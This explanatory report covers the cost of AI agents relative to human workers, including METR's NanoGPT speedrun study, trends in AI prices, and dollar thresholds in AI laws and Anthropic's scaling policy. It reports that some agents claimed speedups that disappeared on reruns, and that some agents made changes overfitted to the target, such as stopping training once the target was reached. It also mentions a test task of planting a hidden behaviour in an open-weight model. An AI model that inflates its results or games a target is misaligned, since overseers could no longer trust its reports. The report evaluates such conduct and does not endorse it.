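The cost of human work depends on the person's speed as well as their wage. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real issues from METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. On one issue, a maintainer needed 5 minutes and a contractor 81. At $143.61 an hour for both, that is $12 for the maintainer and $194 for the contractor. An agent that fixed the issue for $50 would therefore cost about four times as much as the maintainer but about a quarter as much as the contractor.

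METR bases its time horizons mostly on people who, like the contractors, are skilled but new to the task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that its time estimates are probably longer than an expert who already knew the project would need. The agents also lack that background, so the comparison is a fair test of ability. But it would make the agent look misleadingly good to an employer deciding whether to replace the maintainer.

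### The NanoGPT study

METR's study of the expenditure horizon applied the measure to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Each record builds on the previous one. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

The contest suits the measure because progress has been fairly steady and checking a training run takes less than two minutes. The contest also resembles work at AI companies. Muon, a training method invented for the contest, is now widely used on larger models.

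METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors about six of their records. The contributors had spent about 142 hours on these records, mostly on ideas that failed, for a combined speedup of 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind every record from the code and discussion, which gave about 10 hours for each 1%. For the six records from the interviews, its estimates were 37% too low in total, so METR multiplied all the model's estimates by 1.58.

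Each 1% of speedup took about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, based on a junior AI researcher's salary of $300,000 a year, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. The cost per 1% stayed surprisingly steady as the training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half, though METR doubts it would over a wider range. All the work on the contest came to about 1,650 hours, or $250,000.

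These figures are probably too low because they leave out the research papers that inspired some records and the time people spent thinking and talking about the contest. One contributor put that time at about 500 hours over the year, or 28 hours for each of their 18 records, although METR's summary of the interviews mentions only several days. The figures may also leave out people who tried to set a record but never did.

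Six models worked alone, starting from record 78, a time of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days on tokens and GPU time combined. METR gave them continuous access to 32 GPUs. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its harness was inefficient and that a better one would have needed fewer experiments.

A program's running time varies slightly from run to run, so an agent that tests hundreds of versions and keeps the fastest will keep some that only happened to run fast. METR reran every version that an agent had claimed as an improvement more than 40 times. In these reruns, the gains claimed by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. Claude Opus 4.8 had made the program about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 had made it about 1% faster.

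A model's expenditure horizon is the sum at which its curve meets the human rate of $2,500 per 1% gain. It was $0 for GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, and $600 to $3,300 for the other four models. Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, $3,300, at which it and a person would each be expected to gain about 1.3%. With $10,000, Opus 4.8 gained 1.5%, while a person would gain 4% at the human rate.

A horizon of $3,300 is about 1% of the $250,000 of human work that went into the contest. METR concluded that agents working alone had little effect on the contest's progress up to that point.

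Some of the verified gains also came from poor work. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the agents' ideas good enough to accept, and liked a change by GPT-5.5 that loaded data faster. He would have rejected others that were too closely fitted to the target, such as stopping the training as soon as the model reached it. METR estimates that acceptable ideas provided roughly 60% of the speedup from Opus 4.8 and 50% of that from GPT-5.5. That leaves gains of about 0.9% and 0.5%, which a person would produce for about $2,250 and $1,250. If only acceptable work counts, those amounts are upper limits on the two horizons.

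Other features of the test could bias the result in either direction. Earlier AI work had contributed to record 78, so the agents may have had fewer easy improvements left to find. On the other hand, OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they train their models on this contest. METR discarded an earlier set of runs, which started from record 12, because the models seemed to know some of the later records. It found no sign that any model knew the records after 78.

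### Changing the assumed human cost

METR recalculated the horizons of its two best agents using a lower and a higher cost for human labor. Each wage in the table would produce the corresponding cost if a 1% speedup takes 16 hours.

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Equivalent hourly wage | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $63 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $156 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
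| $10,000 | $625 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Between the top and bottom rows, the human cost rises tenfold and the horizon of Opus 4.8 rises 120-fold, although the agent is the same. The horizon rises so much because the agent's curve climbs early and then flattens. When human work is cheap, a person overtakes the agent while it is still making its first small gains, but when human work is expensive, the person has to match nearly everything the agent will ever find. At $10,000 per 1%, matching the agent's final result costs more than the $10,000 METR spent on the run, so the $14,400 figure seems to be based on the assumption that the agent would have found nothing more after the run ended.

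An employer's pay scale can therefore change whether an agent or a person is the better choice for a given budget. For a company whose researchers cost $1 million a year, or $500 an hour, a 1% speedup would cost $8,000 if they also took 16 hours. That company would keep using the same agent at budgets where an employer paying $150 an hour would have switched to people. However, the better-paid researchers might also work faster.

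These studies use similar wages for skilled technical staff. Ord's $120 an hour would put a 1% speedup at $1,920, and the $165 implied by Cottier and colleagues' estimate for AI research staff would put it at $2,640. The number of hours is less certain. METR's 95% confidence interval for its correction factor runs from 1.07 to 2.62, which would put a 1% speedup at between 11 and 26 hours, or $1,600 to $3,900 at METR's wage. That range covers only the error in scaling up the model's estimates.

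METR argues that the measure still works for comparing agents, because changing the human cost should not change their relative positions much. The table only partly supports this. Opus 4.8's horizon is about 1.5 times as long as GPT-5.5's in the two lower rows, but shorter in the top row.

### Computing on only one side of the comparison

The agents' costs in the NanoGPT study include GPU time, but the human cost of $2,500 covers only labor. This difference appears to favor people, since most of the agents' spending went to experiments.

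METR left GPU time out of the human cost because the contributors used little of it. Each of the two it interviewed had spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their records, often working on a single GPU or a free online service. One told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." The contributor with 18 records had spent about $3,000, or $170 per record. The six records that METR asked about took an average of 24 hours each, or about $3,600 of labor per record, so including that contributor's GPU time would have raised the human cost by around 5%. For the other contributor, who had fewer records, the increase would have been nearer 10%.

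Excluding the cost of experiments from the agents' spending would not have changed the result much either. Opus 4.8 improved the program by about 1.5% in total, which a person would do for $3,750. Its horizon could not exceed $3,750 even if all its computing were free, and METR measured it at $3,300. The exclusion would matter more in research where people also need expensive experiments, such as work on the largest models.

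### When the measure stops working

An agent that beats people at every budget has no finite expenditure horizon, because the curves never cross. METR expects this to happen eventually, and says that if it held across all of AI research, AI companies would, by many definitions, have automated that research. Human-relative cost could still be calculated, because it requires only the cost of reaching the same score. If the curves do cross but are nearly parallel, a small error in either one can move the crossing point a long way.

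The measure also requires fairly steady progress. In the later part of the NanoGPT contest, no record improved the time by more than 8%, so an average cost per 1% improvement is meaningful. But mathematicians may work on an unsolved Erdős problem for decades without results until somebody finds a proof, and nobody knows what another year of their work would achieve.

A third difficulty is that people and agents often work together. A team could do better at every budget than either would alone, and then the crossing point between the person and the agent is little help in deciding how to spend the money. Working with AI can also make people less productive, as a 2025 study cited by METR found. METR says the ideal test would compare people with and without AI help, but such an experiment is hard to organize. Even finding people who work without AI can be hard. In one set of tasks that Kwa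 and colleagues used, the people providing the human scores had access to AI tools.

The simplest kind of teamwork is easier to price. Suppose an agent tries a task for C, a person checks the result for K, and if it is wrong, the person does the task from scratch for H. If the agent succeeds with probability R, the expected cost is

C + K + (1 − R) × H

which is less than H only when R is greater than (C + K)/H. METR's note mentions a similar approach in GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks, which counts the cost of the model's work, an expert's review and any work the expert has to redo.

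In the METR paper, maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to review an agent's attempt at an issue. For an issue they could fix themselves in 5 minutes, the agent has to succeed more than 70% of the time to save money, even if its tokens are free. That threshold doesn't depend on the maintainers' wage, because the same wage applies to reviewing and fixing. For the issue that took a contractor 81 minutes, with a contractor's average review time of 8 minutes, an agent with free tokens would save money if it succeeded just over 10% of the time.

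## Falling prices and how fast a fixed sum buys more

Comparisons between AI and human workers go out of date because AI prices change much faster than wages. Estimates of how fast AI prices fall range from 7% to 900-fold per year, mostly because researchers are pricing different things.

### Four prices that people confuse

The price per token is what a provider charges for a unit of text. The price of a fixed score is the least a buyer must pay to reach a stated result on a benchmark. The price per completed task is the average amount a buyer pays to complete a task across the models on sale, so it also depends on how many tokens those models use. The cost of running the best model is what a buyer pays to use whichever model is best at the time.

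The four can move in different directions in the same year, as in this invented example.

| | Best model, year 1 | Best model, year 2 | Small model, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $8 | $1 |
| Tokens per task | 100,000 | 500,000 | 200,000 |
| Cost per task | $1.00 | $4.00 | $0.20 |
| Score | 60% | 80% | 60% |

The new best model's tokens cost 20% less than the old one's, but running it costs four times as much per task. The other new model scores 60% for a fifth of what that score used to cost. Buyers who split their tasks evenly between the two new models pay an average of $2.10 per task, more than double the old price.

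Epoch AI found that reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. The cost fell only about threefold, so the newer model's tokens must have been nearly three times as expensive. Token prices therefore rose even though the cost of reaching the same score was falling at a rate of about fivefold a year.

### Prices per token

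OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020, and Google charged 10 cents for Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) describes this as a 600-fold decline, which works out at about fourfold a year. But this compares two different models, and Gemini 2.0 Flash is one of the cheaper ones on the market.

Individual models rarely get much cheaper after release. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices, many from archived web pages. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price of a given model fell by only about 7% a year, while the average price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year. Buyers gained because new models were better than the ones they replaced and cost about the same.

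To measure that gain, Zhu combined 4,605 benchmark scores into a single capability scale and estimated how much more a buyer pays for a more capable model. The calculation uses logarithms of prices:

change in quality-adjusted price = change in average price − (price of capability × change in average capability)

Over a year, this gives 0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51, a fall of about 40%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 10% to 59%.

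The result depends on the distances between models on the scale as well as their order. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones showed signs that models may have trained on the questions. When Zhu removed those six, the order of the models barely changed, but the distances between them changed enough to reduce the estimated fall to 29%. Other ways of handling errors in the capability scale gave falls of up to 59% with all ten benchmarks and about 30% without the six.

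### The price of a fixed score

Another method is to choose a benchmark score, find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and fit a trend. Epoch AI did this in 2025 with six benchmarks and found that the price per token fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

The 900-fold figure seems to come from four models that matched GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a science test. The lowest price for that score fell about 62-fold in seven months, from $7.50 to 12 cents. Extending that trend to a full year gives the 900-fold figure. Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last.

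This study priced tokens without counting how many each model used, so it missed the extra cost of models that reason at length. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, instead calculated what it cost to run each benchmark from start to finish. They fitted the equation

log(cost of running the benchmark) = a + b × score + c × time

where c gives the change in cost over time for models with the same score. They put the scores on a logit scale, ln(Y / (1 − Y)) for a score of Y, because scores rise more slowly near 100%. Their main results exclude any model that an earlier one had beaten on both cost and score.

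| Benchmark | Annual fall in cost | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarize this as 5- to 10-fold a year. The software estimate is based on only 13 data points, and its interval extends below 1, so the cost may not have fallen. Including models that were not the best value lowered the three rates to 3.8, 7.0 and 1.6.

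Epoch AI studied the question again in a September 2026 report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, *The Plunging Price of Thought*. They also counted the tokens each model used, and took the lowest cost of reaching each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, that cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell by 50% to 52% a quarter in mathematics and 39% to 43% in games.

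These studies give very different rates, partly because they price different things over different periods.

| Study | What it prices | Period | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Tokens from the cheapest model at a fixed score | Up to early 2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A full benchmark run at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | The cheapest way to reach a fixed score | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold |
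| Zhu, same model | Tokens from one model over time | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07-fold |
| Zhu, quality-adjusted | Tokens at constant capability, averaged over models | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

Zhu's quality-adjusted rate is low partly because it covers every model in the sample, while Epoch AI assumes that the buyer always switches to the cheapest model that is capable enough. This cannot be the whole explanation, because even when Zhu tracked only the cheapest such model, its price per token fell only 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year, depending on the level of capability. Zhu's index also covers a later period and misses savings from models that need fewer tokens, which were large in the FrontierMath example.

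The estimates for complete benchmark runs are more relevant than those for tokens to what $10,000 will buy next year. But they may be too optimistic for ordinary work, because developers can train models specifically to do well on popular benchmarks, and Emberson and Roodman acknowledge that real users don't constantly switch to the cheapest model.

### The price of a completed task

Zhu also tried to measure the quality-adjusted price of completing a task by multiplying token prices by the number of output tokens each model used on a fixed set of tasks. Three series, all ending in July 2026, gave contradictory results. The price rose 36% a year in the series starting in April 2025 and 120% a year in the one starting in September 2025, but fell 38% a year in the one starting in March 2026. All three confidence intervals include zero change.

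The token counts are the main weakness. Artificial Analysis measured them once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu applied them to every earlier month. The first version of the paper, from August 2026, reported a per-task result, but Zhu withdrew it in the November revision because the data did not establish it. The study therefore provides no good evidence that the price of a completed task has risen or fallen.

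### The cost of running the best model

Buyers who always want the best model have seen their costs rise. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that running the record-holding model on their three benchmarks became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only five to seven record-holders. Costs can rise even when tokens get cheaper. If each token costs a tenth as much but setting a new record takes 100 times as many tokens, the record costs 10 times as much.

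Over the period studied, a fixed sum came to buy much better results in mathematics but only slightly better ones in science. On GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, roughly half the progress was associated with higher spending, and models under a fixed cost limit had stopped improving much. Cost mattered far less on the other two benchmarks. On AIME, a mathematics benchmark, a model that cost 10 cents to run did about as well as a $1 model had three months earlier.

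Developers' costs have also risen. The Hindustan Times article *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training the leading models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

### Hardware, algorithms and competition

A provider can lower its price because chips have improved, because its models need less computation, or because competitors force it to accept a smaller profit. Gundlach and colleagues separated these causes by studying open-weight models. Any company can run one and sell access to it, so the price should stay close to the cost of computing. They therefore treated the fall in open-weight prices as technical progress. Hardware improvements make the same performance about 30% cheaper each year, so they divided the fall by that improvement and attributed the rest to algorithms.

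The same reasoning gives an estimate for competition, which is the ratio of the fall across all models to the fall for open-weight models.

| Cause | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| **All three multiplied** | **5.3-fold** | **11.7-fold** |

"Algorithms" here covers everything apart from hardware and competition, including better training data, training small models on the output of large ones, and designs that use only part of the model for each token.

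The split is much less certain than the table suggests. On GPQA Diamond, the 90% confidence interval for open-weight models runs from 2.2- to 9.6-fold, so competition may have contributed nothing. If Gundlach and colleagues had also included open-weight models that weren't good value, the fall on GPQA Diamond would have been 1.2-fold, less than the improvement in hardware alone.

Competition cannot keep lowering prices indefinitely, because a provider with almost no profit left has little room to cut them. Emberson and Roodman's results fit this. Averaged over their five benchmarks, the cost of reaching a given score fell by 66% a quarter when a model first achieved it, but by only 32% a quarter two years later. Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first company to offer a new ability can charge extra until others catch up, although they did not test this explanation.

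### Following one result through time

The cost of solving puzzles on ARC-AGI-1, an older test from ARC Prize, is a popular example of falling prices. The cost figures begin in December 2024 with the preview of OpenAI's o3.

| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 1,024 samples per task | 87.5% | $4,560 (estimate) |
| o3 preview, 6 samples per task | 75.7% | $26 (estimate) |
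| Grok 4 | about 68% | about $1 |
| GPT-5 | 65.7% | $0.51 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.8% | $0.67 |

The figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are from The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*, and those for GPT-5.1 are from Aigazine, which took them from ARC Prize's leaderboard. ARC Prize estimated both o3 costs by multiplying the number of tokens by the price of a later model, o3-pro, which was $80 per million tokens.

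The cost fell about 40-fold in a year, from $26 for the cheaper o3 run to 67 cents for GPT-5.1. Aigazine reports a 300-fold fall because it uses an earlier figure of $200 for the o3 run, which ARC Prize has since revised to $26. GPT-5.1 also scored about three points lower than o3, so matching o3's score might have cost more.

The more expensive run is even harder to price. ARC Prize says it used about 172 times as much computing as the cheaper one, which would have put its cost at about $34,000 per task under the earlier estimate. Gundlach and colleagues give about $3,000.

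Even a 40-fold fall in price was enough to make AI cheaper than a person. A person would charge about $5, while an attempt by the o3 preview cost five times that amount and an attempt by GPT-5.1 cost about a seventh of it.

A similar series for GPQA Diamond continues into 2026. Pplware reports that answering 81.25% of the questions correctly cost 30 cents per question with o3 and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. That 725-fold fall works out to at least 80-fold a year, much faster than Emberson and Roodman's average of 13-fold, so neither this example nor the ARC-AGI-1 series is a good guide to how quickly costs usually fall.

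### When a cost will reach a given sum

If a task costs X today and the cost falls r-fold a year, it will cost X/rᵗ after t years. Setting this equal to a threshold T and solving for t gives

t = ln(X/T) / ln(r)

A task that costs $1 million today would reach $10,000 after the following times.

| Annual fall | Time |
|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 9 years |
| 5-fold | 2.9 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years |
| 13-fold | 1.8 years |

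The answer is nearly the same for 10-fold and 13-fold, but it differs by six years between 1.7-fold and 5-fold. Statistical uncertainty also matters, since the confidence interval that Gundlach and colleagues give for GPQA Diamond is consistent with anything from 1.9 to 5.1 years.

The formula also assumes a constant rate, whereas Emberson and Roodman found that declines slow down. If the quarterly fall in a task's cost slowed steadily from 66% to 32% over the two years after a system first did the task, the cost would fall 100-fold in about 1.4 years. For a two-year-old ability whose cost keeps falling by 32% a quarter, the same fall would take three years. A new and expensive ability may therefore become cheap sooner than the average rate suggests.

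None of this applies to a task that no system can yet do, because there is no starting cost X. A regulator who wants to know when the cost of a task will fall below a sum named in a law first needs someone to do the task with an AI system and record the cost.

### Budgets that include people and data

The prices of human labor and private datasets don't fall with the price of tokens. If a project spends F on inputs with stable prices and V on inputs that get r times cheaper each year, its cost after t years is

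F + V/rᵗ

In the document-sorting project, data and labor cost $2,700, and compute and access cost $900. If compute and access become five times cheaper each year, they will cost $36 after two years, and the whole project will cost $2,736. That is only 24% less than the original total, despite the 96% fall in the cost of compute and access. The total cannot fall below $2,700 unless the buyer finds a cheaper source of data or labels.

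Even a 24% fall may be too optimistic, because the estimates of fivefold or more are for running models, while $500 of the $900 pays for GPUs to train one. If GPU prices fall by 30% a year and the training takes the same number of hours, the $500 becomes $245 after two years. If tokens also become five times cheaper each year, the total would then be $2,961, a fall of 18%.

Cheaper attempts affect the chance of success more than they affect the project's cost. At today's prices, $3,600 pays for the data, the labels and one attempt, which has a 25% chance of producing a good model. If compute and access both became five times cheaper each year, then after two years the same $3,600 would cover the data, the labels and 25 attempts at $36 each. If the attempts were independent, at least one would almost certainly succeed. An evaluator who looked only at the cost of a project with one attempt,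 which would fall by 24%, would miss how much more the original budget could achieve.

Once attempts are this cheap, a buyer's extra money is better spent on data, because more attempts don't help if the dataset is too poor.

Buyers can also change the mix of inputs as prices change. If a model learns to label legal documents as well as the annotators do, the buyer can replace $1,200 of labor with tokens, which lowers the minimum cost from $2,700 to $1,500.

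### Rises and cuts in 2026

Zhu's quality-adjusted index fell over 2025, but the central estimate for January to July 2026 is a 5% rise, with an interval from a 17% fall to a 32% rise. Half the total change over the study came in two months, February and September 2025, when cheap and capable models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. A few months without such a release are therefore weak evidence that the decline has ended.

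Some buyers faced higher prices in 2026, including those who moved from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra and those who kept using Claude Sonnet 5 after its introductory price ended.

Moving away from flat-rate plans also raises prices, in a way that these studies don't measure. If a programmer pays $20 a month for a plan and uses tokens with a list price of $200, a switch to charging by the token raises the bill tenfold, although the list price hasn't changed. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* describes subscribers' related impression that the credits in their paid plans run out sooner as companies release new models.

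Prices can also rise when a cheap provider stops offering an old model. Gundlach and colleagues found such rises in their data and excluded them because they are weak evidence about technical progress. But a company that had built its software around the old model would still have to pay more or switch models.

A project that trains its own model is also exposed to rises in GPU rents, even when tokens are getting cheaper.

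PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reported in August that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen their token prices within six weeks. Anthropic later priced Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. According to Xataka, Anthropic says the model performs as well as Claude Fable 5.1 on many tasks. Fable 5.1 costs $10 and $50, so a buyer who switched for those tasks would pay 60% less per token.

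### What inflation adjustment corrects

Adjusting a sum for inflation keeps its general purchasing power the same. If prices across the economy rise by 3% a year, $10,000 today buys as much as $10,609 will in two years. An evaluator needs this adjustment to compare wages or dataset prices from different years. It makes little difference to AI prices, because correcting for 3% inflation turns a fivefold annual fall into a 5.15-fold one.

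Adjusting a sum for inflation does not keep constant what it can buy in AI. At 3% annual inflation, $10,000 becomes $10,609 after two years. If the cost of a given ability falls fivefold a year, that $10,609 will buy as much as about $265,000 buys today. Buying only what $10,000 buys today would take $400, so the sum would have to fall, but adjusting for inflation raises it.

Official price indices would probably miss most of the change even if they included AI. Zhu points out that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics measures software prices by following the same products over time, without adjusting for quality. This method missed an estimated 86% of the fall in Zhu's quality-adjusted token price.

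An AI price index could adjust the sum in the right direction, but someone would have to choose the index. Over two years, Zhu's figure of a 40% annual price fall would reduce $10,000 to about $3,600, while Emberson and Roodman's figure of a 13-fold annual fall would reduce it to $59.

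## Dollar thresholds in laws and company safety policies

Legislators and AI companies have written dollar thresholds into rules meant to last for years, even though AI prices can change within months. A threshold can be based on the cost of training a model, the spending limit for an attempt at a dangerous task, or a company's revenue. Only the spending limit states what AI can do for a given sum. Training cost roughly indicates what a model can do, and revenue mainly indicates whether a company can afford to comply.

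### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, test for the ability to cause mass casualties or very costly damage, and hire outside auditors. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) lists the bill as failed after the governor vetoed it that September.

The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) was a bill that covered a model if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as adding two numbers) and that computing cost more than $100 million. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model, meaning training it further on additional data, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

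Developers had to calculate the cost at average market prices for cloud computing when training began, whatever they paid. A company that trained a model on its own chips for $60 million would still have exceeded the limit if renting them would have cost $120 million, roughly the ratio that Cottier and colleagues found. Spending on data and staff did not count.

Because every developer had to use market prices, the $100 million threshold was in effect a second limit on computing. At $2.50 per GPU hour it allowed 40 million hours, and at $2 it allowed 50 million. The bill left developers to make a reasonable assessment of the average price, which gave them some leeway near the limit. At the GPU prices quoted earlier, a run of 40 million hours costs between $80 million and $140 million.

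An earlier draft had no dollar condition. As thezvi explains in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, it covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and any model expected to have capabilities similar to those of a model trained with that much computing in 2024. The final text dropped the clause about similar capabilities and added the $100 million condition. The dropped clause would have applied to developers who used better methods to get the same result from less computing, but they would have found it harder to know in advance whether the bill applied to them.

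A state agency would have reset both computing limits every year from 2027. Inside Global Tech notes that the agency could not have changed the dollar limits. Those limits would have risen with California's consumer price index, rounded to the nearest $100.

### What falling prices do to a threshold

If $100 million buys 10²⁶ operations today and the price of computing falls by 30% a year, the same sum will buy 10²⁶ / 0.7ᵗ operations after t years.

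| Years from now | Cost of 10²⁶ operations | Operations that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 | $70 million | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | $49 million | 2.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | $34 million | 2.9 × 10²⁶ |

A model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations costs $200 million today, so a rule with a $100 million limit, like SB 1047, covers it. In two years the same training run will cost $98 million, and the rule will no longer apply. Adjusting the limit for inflation makes the problem worse, because at 3% inflation it rises to $109 million after three years, which will buy 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

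For fine-tuning, the $10 million limit takes longer to affect which models the rule covers, about three years. At today's price in this example, 3 × 10²⁵ operations cost $30 million, so the computing limit decides coverage.

This drift is a defect if legislators want the threshold to identify dangerous models, because a model does not become safer when it becomes cheaper to train. A fixed $100 million threshold still works reasonably well for sparing companies that cannot afford auditors and lawyers.

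Falling prices take models out of a training-cost rule, but they also bring dangerous tasks within an attacker's budget, which can make an inability claim false. Suppose the cheapest way to do such a task with a given system costs $15,000. The claim that the system cannot do it for $10,000 is true. If the cost falls by 30% a year, it will be $10,500 after one year and $7,350 after two, so the claim will become false within two years even if the system stays the same.

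The two figures also need different corrections. Legislators would have to lower the $100 million threshold to keep covering the same models. An evaluator could keep the inability claim true by lowering the $10,000, but the attackers it concerns would still have $10,000. The evaluator should instead repeat the test with the same sum, or with that sum raised for inflation.

### Anthropic's $1,000 per attempt

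Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) included a limit of this kind. The policy set out the safety measures the company would need as its models became more capable, and one of its tests was for early signs that a model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The test's five sample tasks, such as adding a hidden behavior to an open-weight model, were each meant to take a human expert about two to eight hours.

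Anthropic let a model use roughly $1,000 of inference per attempt. The company chose this sum to match the cost of eight hours of an expert's work, which implies a rate of about $125 an hour. The model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it reached the threshold for stricter security if it passed at least half the tasks.

Ten attempts at a task could cost $10,000. A model that succeeded in 10% of attempts would have about a 65% chance of passing. But if every attempt used the full budget, each success would cost $10,000 on average, ten times the expert's pay. Anthropic set the bar this low because it expected that someone could easily make such a model more reliable.

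Under the policy, Anthropic would also raise the budget to account for known ways of getting more from the model that it had not yet implemented. For example, if a technique would halve the cost of a task, a test at $2,000 today shows what $1,000 will buy once somebody uses the technique.

The $1,000 covered only inference. For the task of modifying an open-weight model, the agent also received a cloud account holding at least $250. Under a separate limit for improving the tested model itself, a dangerous ability counted if further training or other techniques could bring it out for less than 1% of the model's total training cost. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that would allow a setup cost of up to $1 million, a thousand times the budget for one attempt.

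### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act originally had dollar limits like California's, but the final version dropped them. The first version, published in March 2025, is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). It used the same two limits as California for a frontier model, 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, with costs based on average US cloud prices. It had no inflation clause.

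The bill also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output. This closed a gap, since a distilled model can have much of the larger model's ability at a small fraction of the training cost. Most of the duties applied only to large developers, defined as those that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, including more than $5 million on at least one of them.

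The text that the New York State Senate passed in June counted only the cost of the final training run, leaving out experiments and earlier failures. It covered a distilled model only if that run cost more than $5 million, so coverage could easily depend on the GPU price assumed. A distilled model that took as many GPU hours as DeepSeek-V3 would cost $5.6 million at $2 per hour, above the limit, but $3.2 million at $1.16, the price used in another estimate for V3.

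Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that its obligations were broad and not specific enough. The law firm Davis Polk reports that she signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

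New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the law's training-cost thresholds. It defines a frontier model solely by a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The definition no longer mentions distillation, so a distilled model trained with fewer operations falls outside it. The heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

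The amendments also reduced the fines. The first version capped the fine for a first violation at 5% of the total computing cost of a developer's frontier models. The version that passed capped it at $10 million, and the amended law caps it at $1 million. The percentage-based cap would have fallen as training became cheaper and risen as a company did more training.

### Company revenue

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the act's new revenue threshold as identical to the one in California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025. Illinois's SB 315 also uses company revenue. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a revenue threshold to SB 53, initially set at $100 million, to avoid burdening smaller startups.

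| Rule | Operations in training | Training cost | Company revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | over 10²⁶ | over $100 million | none |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | over 10²⁶ | over $100 million | none |
| SB 53 | over 10²⁶ | none | over $500 million |
| RAISE Act, as amended | over 10²⁶ | none | over $500 million |

The table leaves out the special rules for fine-tuned and distilled models. DLA Piper (2025) traces the 10²⁶ figure to an executive order by President Biden, since rescinded, and notes that the EU's AI Act applies extra rules from 10²⁵. Neither threshold includes a dollar amount.

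SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act cover any developer that exceeds the computing limit. All covered developers must publish basic information about their models and report serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. In the hypothetical, 10²⁶ operations cost $34 million after three years, so a company with $50 million in revenue might train such a model. SB 1047 would not have covered that company, but these two laws would require it to publish the basic information and report incidents.

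Revenue is easier to check than training cost, and a company knows last year's revenue before it starts a training run. But revenue is a poor measure of risk. A startup with $2 billion from investors and no sales could train one of the world's most capable models without counting as large, unless an affiliated company had enough revenue. California's legislature acknowledged part of this problem. The findings in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

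### Capability bought after training

A limit on training cost doesn't cover capability that users buy later by running the model for longer. A developer could train a smaller model that stays under the limit and have it use more tokens on each task.

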